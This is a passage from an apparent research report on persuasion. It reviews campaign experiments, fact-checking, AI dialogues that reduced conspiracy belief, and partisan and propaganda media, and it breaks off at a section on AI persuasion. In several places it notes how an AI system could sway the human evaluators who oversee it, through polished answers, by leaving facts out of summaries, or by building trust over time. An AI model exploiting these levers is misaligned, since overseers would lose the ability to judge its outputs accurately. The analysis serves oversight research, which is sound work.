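Participants also learned from the messages about Trump. They rated him lower on the subject a message criticized, but their overall opinion of him hardly changed. If they had refused to believe bad news, the specific rating should not have dropped either. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a person can accept a new fact and still give it very little weight.

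Some Republicans moved to Biden after seeing messages in his favor. Kalla told Grossmann that the effect was similar among strong and weak Republicans. Specific messages also worked better than vague ones. Many Democratic attacks at the time called Trump a danger to democracy without saying what he had done. The three most effective messages in favor of Biden described his response to Ebola as vice president, laws he had helped to pass with Republican votes, and his childhood in a family that struggled to find work. The last had almost no policy content, but the information was new to many people.

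Participants answered moments after seeing a message, and Kalla warned against taking the effect sizes literally. Comparing the effects for Trump and Biden is more informative, although the two candidates differed in many ways besides fame.

The pattern appeared four years later with Kamala Harris, another lesser-known Democrat. *What's better than calling Trump weird?*, published by Broockman and Kalla in early August 2024, reported on a survey of more than 100,000 Americans who watched one of 76 political video ads or an unrelated one. Ads praising Harris increased support for her. Ads attacking Trump moved a few people from supporting him to undecided, but did not win Harris votes. In a separate survey of swing-state voters, half did not know that Harris opposed cuts to Social Security benefits.

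Broockman and Kalla collected the 2024 data while advising Democratic consultants, and they wrote the article as campaign advice. In it, they note that some damaging facts about Trump were new to voters but did not surprise them. Evidence changes people's views only if it differs from what they already expect. A persuader who wants to change opinions of a famous person therefore needs facts that are both new and unexpected, and few may exist.

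### Advertising for president and for state treasurer

Survey experiments make people look at a message and then ask them about it immediately afterward. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) examines whether prior knowledge matters in actual elections by combining records of television ads with county results from more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. All the candidates it compares had party labels, but voters know far less about candidates for state treasurer than about candidates for president.

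Campaigns may advertise most where they expect to do well, which would make ads look more effective than they are. The researchers used two designs to address this. The first followed counties over time and compared each one with others in the same state and year. The second, which was stricter, compared neighboring counties in the same state on opposite sides of a television market boundary. For instance, Indiana and Cambria counties in Pennsylvania are both largely rural and both gave Mitt Romney about 58 percent of the vote in 2012, but one receives Pittsburgh's stations and the other Johnstown's.

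The table shows how much a party's vote share rose when it aired 100 more ads than its rival in the last two months of the campaign. The last column gives the change in vote share when the balance of ads goes from extremely unfavorable (three standard deviations below the average) to extremely favorable (three above).

| Office | 100 more ads, all counties | 100 more ads, border counties | Extreme change in the balance of ads |
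|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.03 pp | 0.02 pp | 0.5 pp |
| US Senate | 0.06 pp | 0.04 pp | 1.0 pp |
| Governor | 0.09 pp | 0.06 pp | 1.35 pp |
| US House | 0.09 pp | 0.08 pp | 0.9 pp |
| State attorney general | 0.26 pp | 0.19 pp | 1.6 pp |
| State treasurer | 0.34 pp | 0.35 pp | 1.5 pp |

In the border counties, an ad advantage had about 19 times as large an effect in a race for treasurer as in a race for president. Sides and colleagues found that ads for one office had little effect on results for others, whereas ads that brought a party's supporters to the polls would have helped the party's other candidates too. They also found that advertising was not consistently related to which party's supporters turned out. In surveys of hundreds of thousands of voters, ads were more closely tied to knowledge and opinions of the candidates in the less prominent races.

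Saturation is another possible explanation. The average county received more than 2,700 presidential ads in those two months but fewer than 200 for treasurer, so an extra hundred ads was a much larger proportional increase in the treasurer's race. However, the researchers saw little sign of diminishing returns except at very high levels of advertising, so saturation is less likely to explain the whole difference.

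The results support the informational view, but the last column shows its limits. Even in races that most voters know almost nothing about, an extreme advantage in television ads moved the vote by only one or two points. Low prior knowledge makes people easier to persuade, but only if a message reaches them and they take it in.

### Parallel updating across political groups

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) argues from a series of randomized experiments that people on both sides of a policy issue normally move in the direction of the information they receive, by roughly similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about as wide as before. If party loyalty governed how people treat information, the two parties would react differently to the same argument. In the extreme case, called backlash, the argument would strengthen the views it was meant to change.

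One experiment in Coppock's 2021 draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* tested a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a single flat rate of income tax. Participants came from an online labor market and from a group of policy professionals, such as journalists and congressional staff. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to read the article, then asked everyone to rate a flat tax from 1 to 7, and asked again ten days later. The table shows the effects in points on that scale.

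| Group | Immediate effect | Effect after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, online sample | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Democrats, online sample | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Republicans, policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Democrats, policy professionals | 0.29 | 0.13 |

A shift of half a point to a full point on a seven-point scale is large for a single article, particularly one that Coppock says "lacks strong evidence for its claims". The professionals, who presumably knew more about tax policy, moved about half as much. Every group moved toward the author's position, although the effect on Democratic professionals was small enough to be due to chance. The typical effect across the book's experiments was smaller, around 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation, and between a third and a half of it remained after ten days.

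These results are strong evidence against backlash, but weaker evidence against the idea that party loyalty affects how far people move. Several scholars made this point in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion of the book. John Sides asked whether movement still counts as parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. In the online sample above, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. Andrew Little argued that when people reason toward conclusions they like, they may usually respond less to unwelcome evidence. An experiment that looks only for movement in the wrong direction would miss this.

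Larry Bartels argued in 2002 that Democrats and Republicans who learn from the same events should gradually come to agree, so a gap that never closes is a sign of bias. John Bullock replied in 2009 that they need to converge only if the thing they are judging stays the same, and parties change. A persistent gap therefore cannot settle whether partisans are biased. Either way, it is weak evidence of a ceiling on persuasion, because two groups can both change their views a lot and remain equally far apart.

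Coppock's conclusions cover facts and arguments, not messages about which groups support a policy. These group cues can be powerful. When Republican voters learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, they usually like it more, and Democratic voters like it less. Group loyalty can therefore block a change of mind, but it can also speed one up if the right group endorses the change. Sides and other critics asked how much of real politics consists of arguments without group cues, and they noted that different groups' opinions often do not move in parallel outside experiments.

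### Fact-checks and candidate support

Factual questions, unlike policy questions, have a right answer that people can move toward. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and colleagues (2020) tested corrections of two claims Trump made during the 2016 campaign. The first, from his convention speech, was that crime was rising, and the correction cited official figures showing a long-term fall. The second, from a televised debate, was about jobs. Both corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but neither changed how favorably people viewed him.

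In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing the false claims without a correction raised belief in them by less than 0.07 points. In an earlier book, Porter and Wood tested more than fifty corrections and, as Coppock reports, found no case of backlash.

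The unchanged support for Trump can be explained without assuming that loyal supporters resist facts. A supporter's opinion of a candidate draws on hundreds of things, and one wrong statistic about crime is a small part of it. Many supporters may also have already assumed that politicians exaggerate. Their belief about crime rested on much less information, so the same correction could change it a good deal.

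Correcting a false claim does not always fully undo the attitude it produced. In an experiment by Emily Thorson that Coppock describes, participants read a false and damaging claim about a candidate, and some then read a correction. The correction worked better on their belief in the claim than on their opinion of the candidate, which improved but stayed below that of people who had never seen the claim. Thorson calls this remaining effect a "belief echo".

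Evaluators judge both facts and overall quality. The fact-checking results suggest that they would readily correct a mistaken date once they saw the evidence. But they could still think well of a polished answer after learning that it contained a mistake.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) tested whether evidence could change people's belief in conspiracy theories. Such beliefs seem hard to change quickly, because believers often know a great deal about their theory, have answers to common objections, and distrust the institutions that deny it.

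The 2,190 American participants first described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. They rated their belief from 0 to 100, then held a three-round written conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory by responding to the reasons the participant had given. A control group instead talked with the model about an unrelated subject.

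The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20 percent on average. In the first experiment, belief fell almost 17 points more than in the control group. About a quarter of the participants ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, and the average effect had not faded two months later. Belief also fell among people who said the theory was important to how they saw themselves. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims made by the model as true and one as misleading.

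Tailoring helps to explain why these conversations worked where leaflets and ads did not. A general rebuttal gives a believer one more thing to consider alongside the many reasons they already have, while a tailored one undermines the two or three reasons they find most convincing. Those few reasons may be most of what supports the view, even if it seemed to rest on a lot of evidence.

Follow-up experiments by overlapping teams support this account. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that its persuasive effect depended on its use of facts and evidence, and much less on its manner. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not require special trust in machines. Replications by independent teams would increase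 confidence in the result more than further studies by the same researchers.

This result counts against treating identity and long familiarity as a hard limit on persuasion. It does not show that people will abandon any view on request, since the average participant still believed the theory to some degree. The experiments alone also do not show that people move only toward the truth, because AI systems can argue for conspiracy theories too.

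### Values and distrusted sources

Two people can accept the same forecast of what a flat tax would do to growth and inequality and still disagree about whether to have one, because they care about different things. In the discussion of Coppock's book, Little raised this difficulty by asking, "how can we do Bayes' rule on an attitude?" Evidence bears clearly on whether a belief is true, but how it bears on a preference depends on values that the evidence does not address.

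This could produce a real ceiling for factual argument. If someone opposes the death penalty on principle, no number of studies on deterrence will change their position, although a persuader could still appeal to another value or to a group they belong to. Values can also change over the long run. In polls that Coppock examines, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 25 groups of Americans between 2001 and 2019, by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year. On abortion, by contrast, Democrats and Republicans held almost the same average views in the 1970s and 1980s and have since moved far apart. Polls like these cannot separate persuasion from people changing parties, or from new generations replacing older ones.

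Distrust of the source works differently, because it changes what the evidence is worth. Coppock's 2019 draft gives the example of climate skeptics who put the chance that climate change is real at 1 percent. They then see a scientific report that the world is warming. They think scientists would be 99 percent likely to write such a report if climate change were real and 98 percent likely to write it if it were not. Bayes' rule gives their new belief:

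(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0101

Their belief has risen by a hundredth of a percentage point, because they think scientists would write the report 98 percent of the time even if climate change were not real. If they thought that figure was only 5 percent, the same report would raise their belief from 1 percent to about 17 percent. The difference comes entirely from how much they trust the scientists.

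Distrust can therefore create something closer to a true ceiling than familiarity does. If the skeptics assume that scientists coordinate their reports, they learn little more from a thousand reports than from one, and better writing does not help. A persuader can get around this only on questions where there is evidence that does not depend on trust, such as a calculation the listener can repeat or a record they can look up.

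### Familiarity, identity and checkability

The questions in these studies differ in how much people already know, whether a group identity is at stake, and whether anyone can check the answer. The phrase "settled view" tends to conflate these three properties. The table roughly classifies the questions discussed so far.

| Question | Prior knowledge | Identity at stake | Checkable answer | Result |
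|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to vote for Trump, 2020 | Very high | Yes | No | About 1.5 points on the margin |
| Whether to vote for Biden, 2020 | Moderate | Yes | No | About 4 points on the margin |
| Whom to elect as state treasurer | Very low | Partly, through party labels | No | Ads up to 19 times as effective as for president |
| Whether crime has risen | Low | Partly, for the speaker's supporters | Yes | Beliefs more accurate, candidate support unchanged |
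| Whether a favorite conspiracy theory is true | High, but often mistaken | Often | Largely | Belief down by about 20 percent |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of prior knowledge, since the election and the party loyalties were the same. The last row shows that people can change their views even on a very familiar question in which they have a stake, when a persuader can present detailed facts. No study in this group varied all three properties independently, so their separate contributions remain uncertain. Some of the movement on low-salience questions may also come from people who formed an answer only when surveyed.

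An evaluator who compares two explanations of an unfamiliar tax rule has little prior knowledge and usually no group loyalty to defend. Judging by the evidence from treasurer races and the flat-tax article, a single well-written answer could have a large effect on that evaluator. Being able to look up the rule should help, but this takes time, and an evaluator who doesn't do it has only the two answers to rely on.

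## Evidence that sustained partisan and propaganda media change votes and behavior

Most of the experiments described so far measured the effect of a single leaflet, visit or ad. A partisan television channel or radio station can reach the same people every day for years, and its editors decide which events those people hear about. Some researchers therefore think experiments on single messages miss most of the media's influence.

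The effect of partisan media on votes is hard to test because people choose what they watch. Fox News viewers lean Republican, but that could be because Republicans like Fox News. Researchers can rarely assign people to watch a channel for years, so they look for natural experiments, in which an accident such as a cable contract or a range of hills gave some places a channel and not others. The comparison is fair only if the accident affected politics solely through the channel. Researchers cannot prove this "exclusion assumption", but they can check whether the places differed before the channel existed.

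### The spread of Fox News on cable

Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative Fox News Channel in October 1996. Cable companies had room for a limited number of channels, and neighboring towns often got Fox in different years because different companies served them. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed with Fox early, offered the channel in 32.5 percent of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5 percent. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), used these differences in availability to compare 9,256 towns in 28 states.

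Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate the national effect at about 200,000 votes, in an election decided by George W. Bush's 537-vote win in Florida. Towns that later got Fox News had not been moving toward the Republicans between 1988 and 1996.

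The Republican share in Senate races also rose, by 0.7 points, although Fox did not directly cover most of those races. Viewers therefore seem to have moved to the right in general, not just toward Bush. Some of the effect came from higher turnout, particularly among conservatives in Democratic-leaning districts, rather than from people changing their minds.

The table shows how DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated persuasion rates from votes. They measured the audience in two ways, counting either anyone who recalled watching Fox in the past week or only people whose viewing diaries included at least one full half-hour.

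| | Comparing towns within congressional districts | Comparing towns within counties |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on Republican vote share | 0.42 pp | 0.69 pp |
| Extra share of people who recalled watching | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Persuasion rate, people who recalled watching | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| Persuasion rate, diary audience | 11.6% | 28.3% |

The diary measure counts less than a third as many viewers, so the same votes imply a much higher persuasion rate. Most of the range from 3 to 28 percent reflects uncertainty about who was watching.

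These rates are not unusually high. In the same article, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate that visits and phone calls persuaded between 4 and 26 percent of nonvoters to vote, and that a single 30-second ad in a laboratory persuaded about 8 percent of viewers to say they would vote for its sponsor. The outcomes differ, but by this comparison, years of access to Fox did not make its audience unusually easy to persuade.

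The result also depended on choices in the analysis. DellaVigna and Kaplan report that an earlier draft found no effect of Fox News, and they compare the two sets of results in the published article.

### Channel numbers and later elections

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the approximate size of the 2000 effect with new data and a different natural experiment. Viewers flicking through channels are more likely to stop at low numbers, and Fox has a lower number on some cable systems than on others. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that when a lower number led people to watch 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points.

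They then built a statistical model in which people choose news they agree with and the news gradually changes their views, and used it to simulate elections without Fox. According to The Emory Wheel, a student newspaper at Martin's university, they estimated that Fox gave Republicans an extra 0.46 points in the 2000 election, and that this gain grew to 3.59 points four years later and 6.34 by 2008. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects of removing a channel were "larger than we expected".

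The later figures are less certain than the 0.3-point estimate because they rely on extrapolation. Channel positions produce small differences in viewing, whereas removing Fox altogether would be a large change. If each extra minute a week added 0.12 points without limit, an hour of Fox a day would raise the Republican share by roughly 50 points, which is implausible. Either the effect of extra viewing must level off, or the people whose viewing depends on a channel number must be unusually easy to persuade.

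Martin and Yurukoglu attribute the growth of the effect to Fox's larger audience and more conservative slant. In their model, Fox would have attracted the most viewers if its coverage had been much more centrist. Watching Fox also moves viewers to the right in the model, which makes them like Fox more. An experiment with one message is too short to produce this feedback loop.

*From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) extends this work to 2020 and finds that Fox moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right. An increase of 0.05 rating points in Fox's audience, caused by channel position, raised Republican vote shares by at least 0.5 points in recent elections for president, Senate, House and governor. A rating point is one percent of households, so an increase of 0.05 points averaged over a whole week is about five extra minutes of viewing per household. The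 effect on vote shares is close to what Martin and Yurukoglu's estimate would predict, but both projects rely on channel position and would share any flaw in it.

In the early weeks of COVID-19, hardly anyone had a settled view of the disease. Fox downplayed the danger, and *The Effect of Fox News on Health Behavior during COVID-19* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2023) found that this led people to stay at home less and buy fewer protective supplies in places where Fox's channel position gave it a larger audience. Loyal viewers were hearing about an unfamiliar subject from a source they knew, an advantage that an unfamiliar canvasser at the door does not have.

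### Television and radio in Russia and Germany

Americans who received Fox could also watch CNN and the national networks, but during Russia's December 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. About three-quarters of the population could receive it, largely because NTV had taken over transmitters that Soviet planners had built for an educational channel. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2009) compared places with and without the signal.

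In the version published in 2011, access to NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review converts the opposition's gain into a persuasion rate of 7.7 percent. That rate is within the range for Fox, even though NTV's effect on the overall vote was about ten times as large. Much of the gap between the two countries therefore comes from differences in how many people watched and how many were open to being convinced.

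Individual Russians who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after the researchers accounted for how they had planned to vote a month earlier. The effect was smaller among people who knew more about politics and those who used other sources of political news, and larger among retired people, who watched much more television. The government's party was only a few months old, so voters had little prior information about it. That unfamiliarity may explain the result as much as the channel's influence does.

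Interwar Germany provides the most convincing check on the exclusion assumption, because the message changed while the transmitters stayed in place. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena et al., 2015) uses estimated signal strength to measure access to radio. Under the Weimar Republic, the government kept the Nazis off the air and broadcast news favorable to itself, and Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took control of radio, the effect reversed, and radio helped the Nazis in the election campaign that followed. If areas with good reception had simply been more liberal or more urban, this would have pushed the results the same way in both periods.

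Radio later helped the party recruit members. In places where anti-Semitism had been strong historically, the propaganda also led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities and to write anti-Semitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*, but it reduced such acts where anti-Semitism had been weak. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, draws attention to this part of the German findings.

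This is some of the best evidence in the media literature that audiences themselves limit persuasion. A dictatorship with a monopoly on the airwaves could not produce the behavior it wanted everywhere. There was also a backlash, which Coppock's experiments did not find, but those experiments tested facts and arguments about policy rather than calls to hate one's neighbors.

### RTLM radio and the Rwandan genocide

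In 1994, extremists in Rwanda's Hutu majority led a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority, killing at least 500,000 people. The radio station RTLM, which extremists close to the government had founded a year earlier, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. Many journalists and historians have since treated radio as a main cause of the genocide.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, tried to measure how much the radio station RTLM contributed to the Rwandan genocide. Because Rwanda is so hilly, one village could receive RTLM while a similar village behind a ridge could not. Yanagizawa-Drott mapped reception with radio-engineering software and compared it with the number of people later prosecuted for violence in each village. Where coverage was one standard deviation higher, 12 to 13 percent more people took part in the violence. Coverage by another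 station, which had not called for genocide, had no such effect.

Adding up these differences, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or 10 percent of the total. Much of the effect was indirect. Among militia members, the broadcasts drew in about 6,000 people in villages with reception and about 16,000 through the influence of neighboring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest this happened because the radio persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

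The broadcasts stirred up hatred, but they also told listeners that the government would not punish killing or the seizure of Tutsi property, and would encourage both. Someone could act on this information without feeling any differently about Tutsis. The estimate therefore shows that radio changed behavior, but does not measure how much it changed beliefs.

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio was a primary cause. He points out that the violence was national, while RTLM probably reached only part of the country. Some of the most mountainous regions, where one would expect poor reception, were also among the first where killings began. Judges at the international tribunal for Rwanda listed about ten cases in which RTLM named people or places that attackers then targeted. Straus notes that even 200 such cases would be a tiny share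 of the violence, and concludes that radio had a "marginal but real impact".

The two accounts are closer than they first appear. If RTLM was responsible for a tenth of the participants, other causes were responsible for the rest. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) makes a related point about an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's work. Straus argues that radio mattered only within a wider context of violence, and an estimate of the effect of extra radio coverage within that context cannot refute this.

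Danning, who wrote as an employee of an American free-speech organization, argues that reception in a village poorly indicates who listened, because people in the region carry radios to work, gather where the signal is good and pass on what they hear. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then came down to tell everyone the news. Danning also tested whether the coverage data help predict which of two villages had more participants. The model picked the right village 64.4 percent of the time with the data and 64.5 percent without them.

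That test weakens the estimate less than it seems to, because a cause responsible for a tenth of an outcome may add very little to a prediction based on many other factors. Random errors in measuring who listened would also tend to make the estimated effect too small. But errors related to terrain could bias it in either direction, and Danning cites another analysis by Nyseth Brehm that found no significant link between coverage and killing across larger districts. The 10 percent figure is best treated as a rough estimate, with more certainty about the direction of the effect than about its size.

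### The boycott of *The Sun* on Merseyside

The cases so far involve people gaining access to a media source, but *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* (Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof, 2022) studies an area that boycotted one. In April 1989, a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters. *The Sun*, then Britain's best-selling newspaper, published false stories blaming the fans, and people across Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, stopped buying it. The boycott has lasted for decades, during which *The Sun* campaigned hard against the European Union.

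Foos and Bischof compared changes in attitudes on Merseyside with those elsewhere in England over the same years. Hostility to the EU fell by roughly ten percentage points on Merseyside relative to the other areas, and results from the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU fit this pattern. The change was concentrated among working-class people, who had been the newspaper's main readers, and among those who grew up during the boycott.

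A ten-point difference on a subject as prominent as EU membership is far larger than anything in the campaign experiments, but it is also harder to attribute to one cause. Hillsborough left many people in Liverpool angry with the police and the national government as well as a newspaper, and the large EU grants the area received from 1994 may have improved the EU's reputation on their own. The difference was concentrated among former readers, which favors the newspaper explanation. Still, Merseyside is only one area, and anything else that changed there after 1989 could have contributed to the result.

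### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Broockman and Kalla, whose research did much to revive the minimal effects view, also ran the experiment that comes closest to a direct test of sustained exposure (*Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, 2025). In September 2020, they took 763 regular Fox News viewers and offered a randomly chosen group of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week, using quizzes to check that they watched.

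The participants were mostly strong Republicans, and the experiment took place two months before a presidential election. The campaign studies imply that such people should have been among the hardest in the country to persuade. After a month, those paid to watch CNN were 5 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that people suffer from long COVID, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They were 13 points less likely to agree that more police officers would be shot by Black Lives Matter activists if Joe Biden won. Some of their evaluations of politicians also changed.

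Broockman and Kalla attribute much of this to partisan coverage filtering, their term for a channel reporting mostly the facts that suit its side. That month, CNN spent much more time than Fox on the pandemic, while Fox concentrated on violence at protests. People who watched only one channel could doubt every opinion on it and still lack the facts that would have changed their minds. Those who watched CNN also became more likely to say that if Donald Trump did something bad, Fox would not report it.

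About two months after the Fox viewers stopped being paid to watch CNN, most of the effects had receded. A month of CNN had changed what they believed but not what they wanted to watch, so they went back to Fox and it influenced them again. This is strong evidence that settled partisans can be persuaded, and equally strong evidence that the change does not last once they return to their usual media.

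Because the experiment assigned viewers at random, it doesn't rely on the argument that hills or cable contracts made exposure to a channel effectively random. Its main weakness is that it paid participants. Few Fox viewers would watch CNN for hours without being paid, and those who agree to do so for $15 an hour may be more open-minded than those who refuse.

### Why sustained media might succeed where campaigns fail

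A television channel differs from a leaflet in several ways, and researchers can only partly separate the effects of those differences using these studies. The table compares the media cases with two sets of campaign results from earlier in the report.

| Source | Amount of exposure | Rival sources | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late campaign contact, US | Usually one contact | Many | Near zero on vote choice |
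| Acronym's online ads, US | About 754 ads over eight months | Many | Near zero on turnout, vote choice not measured |
| Fox News, US, 2000 | Up to four years of access | Many | 0.4 to 0.7 pp on the vote in towns with access |
| CNN, paid Fox viewers | Up to seven hours a week for a month | Fox, which many had watched daily | 5 to 13 pp on some beliefs |
| NTV, Russia, 1999 | Regular access before the election | Mostly state-controlled television | 6.3 pp for the opposition |

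Greater exposure is the most obvious explanation for these effects, but it is not enough by itself. The effect was larger among retired Russians, who watched more, and Fox's effect grew with its audience. However, retired people differ from others in many ways, and Fox was becoming more slanted as its audience grew. Acronym's campaign also gave people a lot of exposure, yet it had no detectable effect on turnout. An eight-week experiment with chatbots, described in a later section, also had little effect.

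There is better evidence that media persuade more when audiences lack a rival source. Fox had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, and NTV had a smaller effect on people who got political news elsewhere. Both patterns come from comparing different kinds of places or people, but they are consistent across two very different countries. They also fit the near-zero results in American general elections, where voters constantly hear both sides.

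Control over coverage also seems to matter. A campaign cannot stop the evening news from reporting a scandal about its candidate, but a channel can leave the scandal out of its own coverage. An AI system that summarizes documents for an evaluator has similar control over what the evaluator learns. The evaluator can question a claim in the summary, but would have to go back to the documents to notice an omitted fact.

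Trust is harder to measure. Yanagizawa-Drott notes that Rwandans regarded RTLM as a credible provider of news and were suspicious of the state station, which had told them little about the war. Viewers choose Fox and often stay with it for years. In principle they could allow for its slant, as rational listeners would. DellaVigna and Kaplan point out that if they did, the effect of Fox should have shrunk as its bias became well known, but it was at least as large by 2004, though growing audiences could also explain this. They also cite an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which people relied too heavily on advisers whose conflicts of interest they knew about.

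Some of a news source's effect may come from the news it carries, regardless of its slant. In one experiment, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan gave randomly chosen households free subscriptions to either the left-leaning *Washington Post* or the right-leaning *Washington Times* before the 2005 election for governor of Virginia. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated that the *Post* had a persuasion rate of about 11 percent in favor of the Democrat. Support for the Democrat also rose among those who got the *Times*, though chance could explain the increase.

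Finally, people pass on what they hear. In Rwanda, the spread from village to village accounted for more militia violence than direct exposure did. Experiments that randomize individuals can miss this spread. If a woman in the treatment group persuades her husband in the control group, the difference between the groups shrinks even though the total effect has grown. Kalla and Broockman's review included some experiments that randomized whole precincts and also found effects near zero, so social spread does not make campaign contact effective in general. Spread may matter more when a source reaches local leaders or when many people in one place hear it together.

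### Weak points in the natural experiments

The placebo tests for Fox and the reversal in Germany make it unlikely that geographic differences explain all of these results, but other problems remain.

Natural experiments measure the effect only on people whose exposure the accident changed. Estimates based on channel numbers therefore don't capture Fox's effect on people who would watch it wherever it appeared on the dial. They describe casual viewers, who may be easier to persuade than devoted ones or may already have heard less of Fox's message. According to PsyPost's *Fox News exposure linked to Republican gains in elections over two decades*, Ash and colleagues list as open questions whether Fox mainly influences people who already lean Republican, and whether it mainly influences older voters. If most of the effect is Republican-leaning people becoming reliable Republicans, it resembles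 the strengthening of existing loyalties that Lazarsfeld and Berelson described in the 1940s.

Selective publication may also make the typical effect look larger than it is, particularly because researchers using historical data can choose among many outcomes, periods and controls. The unsuccessful early draft on Fox shows how easily a result can appear or vanish. Some null results have been published, however. Danning's survey of this literature includes a study by Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern that found no association between access to West German television and protests against the East German regime.

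These doubts apply more to the size of the effects than to their existence. Four separate data sources (cable rollout, channel position, a newspaper boycott and a randomized experiment with paid viewing) show that long exposure influences people in established democracies.

### How both sets of findings can be right

Some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different quantities. Fox's effect on towns that received it was 0.4 to 0.7 points. Kalla and Broockman's confidence interval for mail, ads and other impersonal contact runs from −0.27 to 0.83 points, which includes effects as large as Fox's. The Fox estimate looks large only when it is calculated per viewer, because only a minority of people watched.

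The same arithmetic applies to small amounts of viewing. A population average of 2.5 extra minutes a week could mean that everybody watched a little more, or that one household in a hundred watched more than four extra hours and the rest none; the average alone cannot distinguish the two. In the second case, a 0.3-point rise in the overall vote would require a 30-point rise in those households.

Time accounts for more of the difference. Early campaign contact moved voters by 3 to 6 points in Kalla and Broockman's data, and the effects had mostly gone by election day. A daily broadcast works against this fading by renewing its effect. Suppose that each week of exposure moves an audience by *a* points and that a fraction *d* of the accumulated effect fades each week. After *t* weeks, the total effect is:

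effect = (a / d) × (1 − (1 − d)^t)

In an invented example where each week of exposure adds 0.5 points (*a*) and the accumulated effect decays by 10 percent a week (*d*), a single week of exposure has an effect of about 0.2 points eight weeks later, which most field experiments could not detect. A year of continuous exposure has an effect of about 5 points. If the exposure then stops, most of the effect disappears within a few months, much as it did for the Fox viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN.

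The effect in this model levels off at *a/d* only because forgetting eventually offsets new exposure. An observer could mistake that level for a ceiling on persuasion, but a persuader twice as effective each week would reach 10 points instead of 5. Like the campaign experiments, the media studies did not vary the persuader's skill step by step, so they cannot show where a true ceiling would be.

An evaluator who works with the same AI system for months is more like a regular viewer of partisan media than a voter who receives one leaflet. If the evaluator comes to trust the system's style or judgment, that trust could affect every later comparison they make.

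## Whether AI persuades beyond the human range

In an October 2023 post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He gave no reasons in the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gave reasons for and against expecting AI to persuade beyond the human range. She imagined telling people that an AI system may lie to them and can fake videos, then letting them talk to it for as long as they like. If about half of them came to trust it above every other source for the next few days, the system would have what she called "highly competent persuasion". She gave a 15 percent chance that this would be possible at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans. She gave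 30 percent each to an AI companion with as much influence as an opinionated partner, and to an assistant that people trust to filter their news.

Barnes was concerned mainly because persuasion is easy to train. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations in which people report whether they changed their minds. She had doubts partly because political canvassing has small effects, and partly because of an evolutionary argument much like Mercier's. She also thought a shortage of personal attention limits human persuaders, in which case AI could have a large influence without being more skilled than they are.

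If the best human persuaders have already reached a ceiling, AI can match them but not beat them. Comparing AI with skilled and motivated people can therefore test whether human performance is the limit.

### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test, four experiments covering 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

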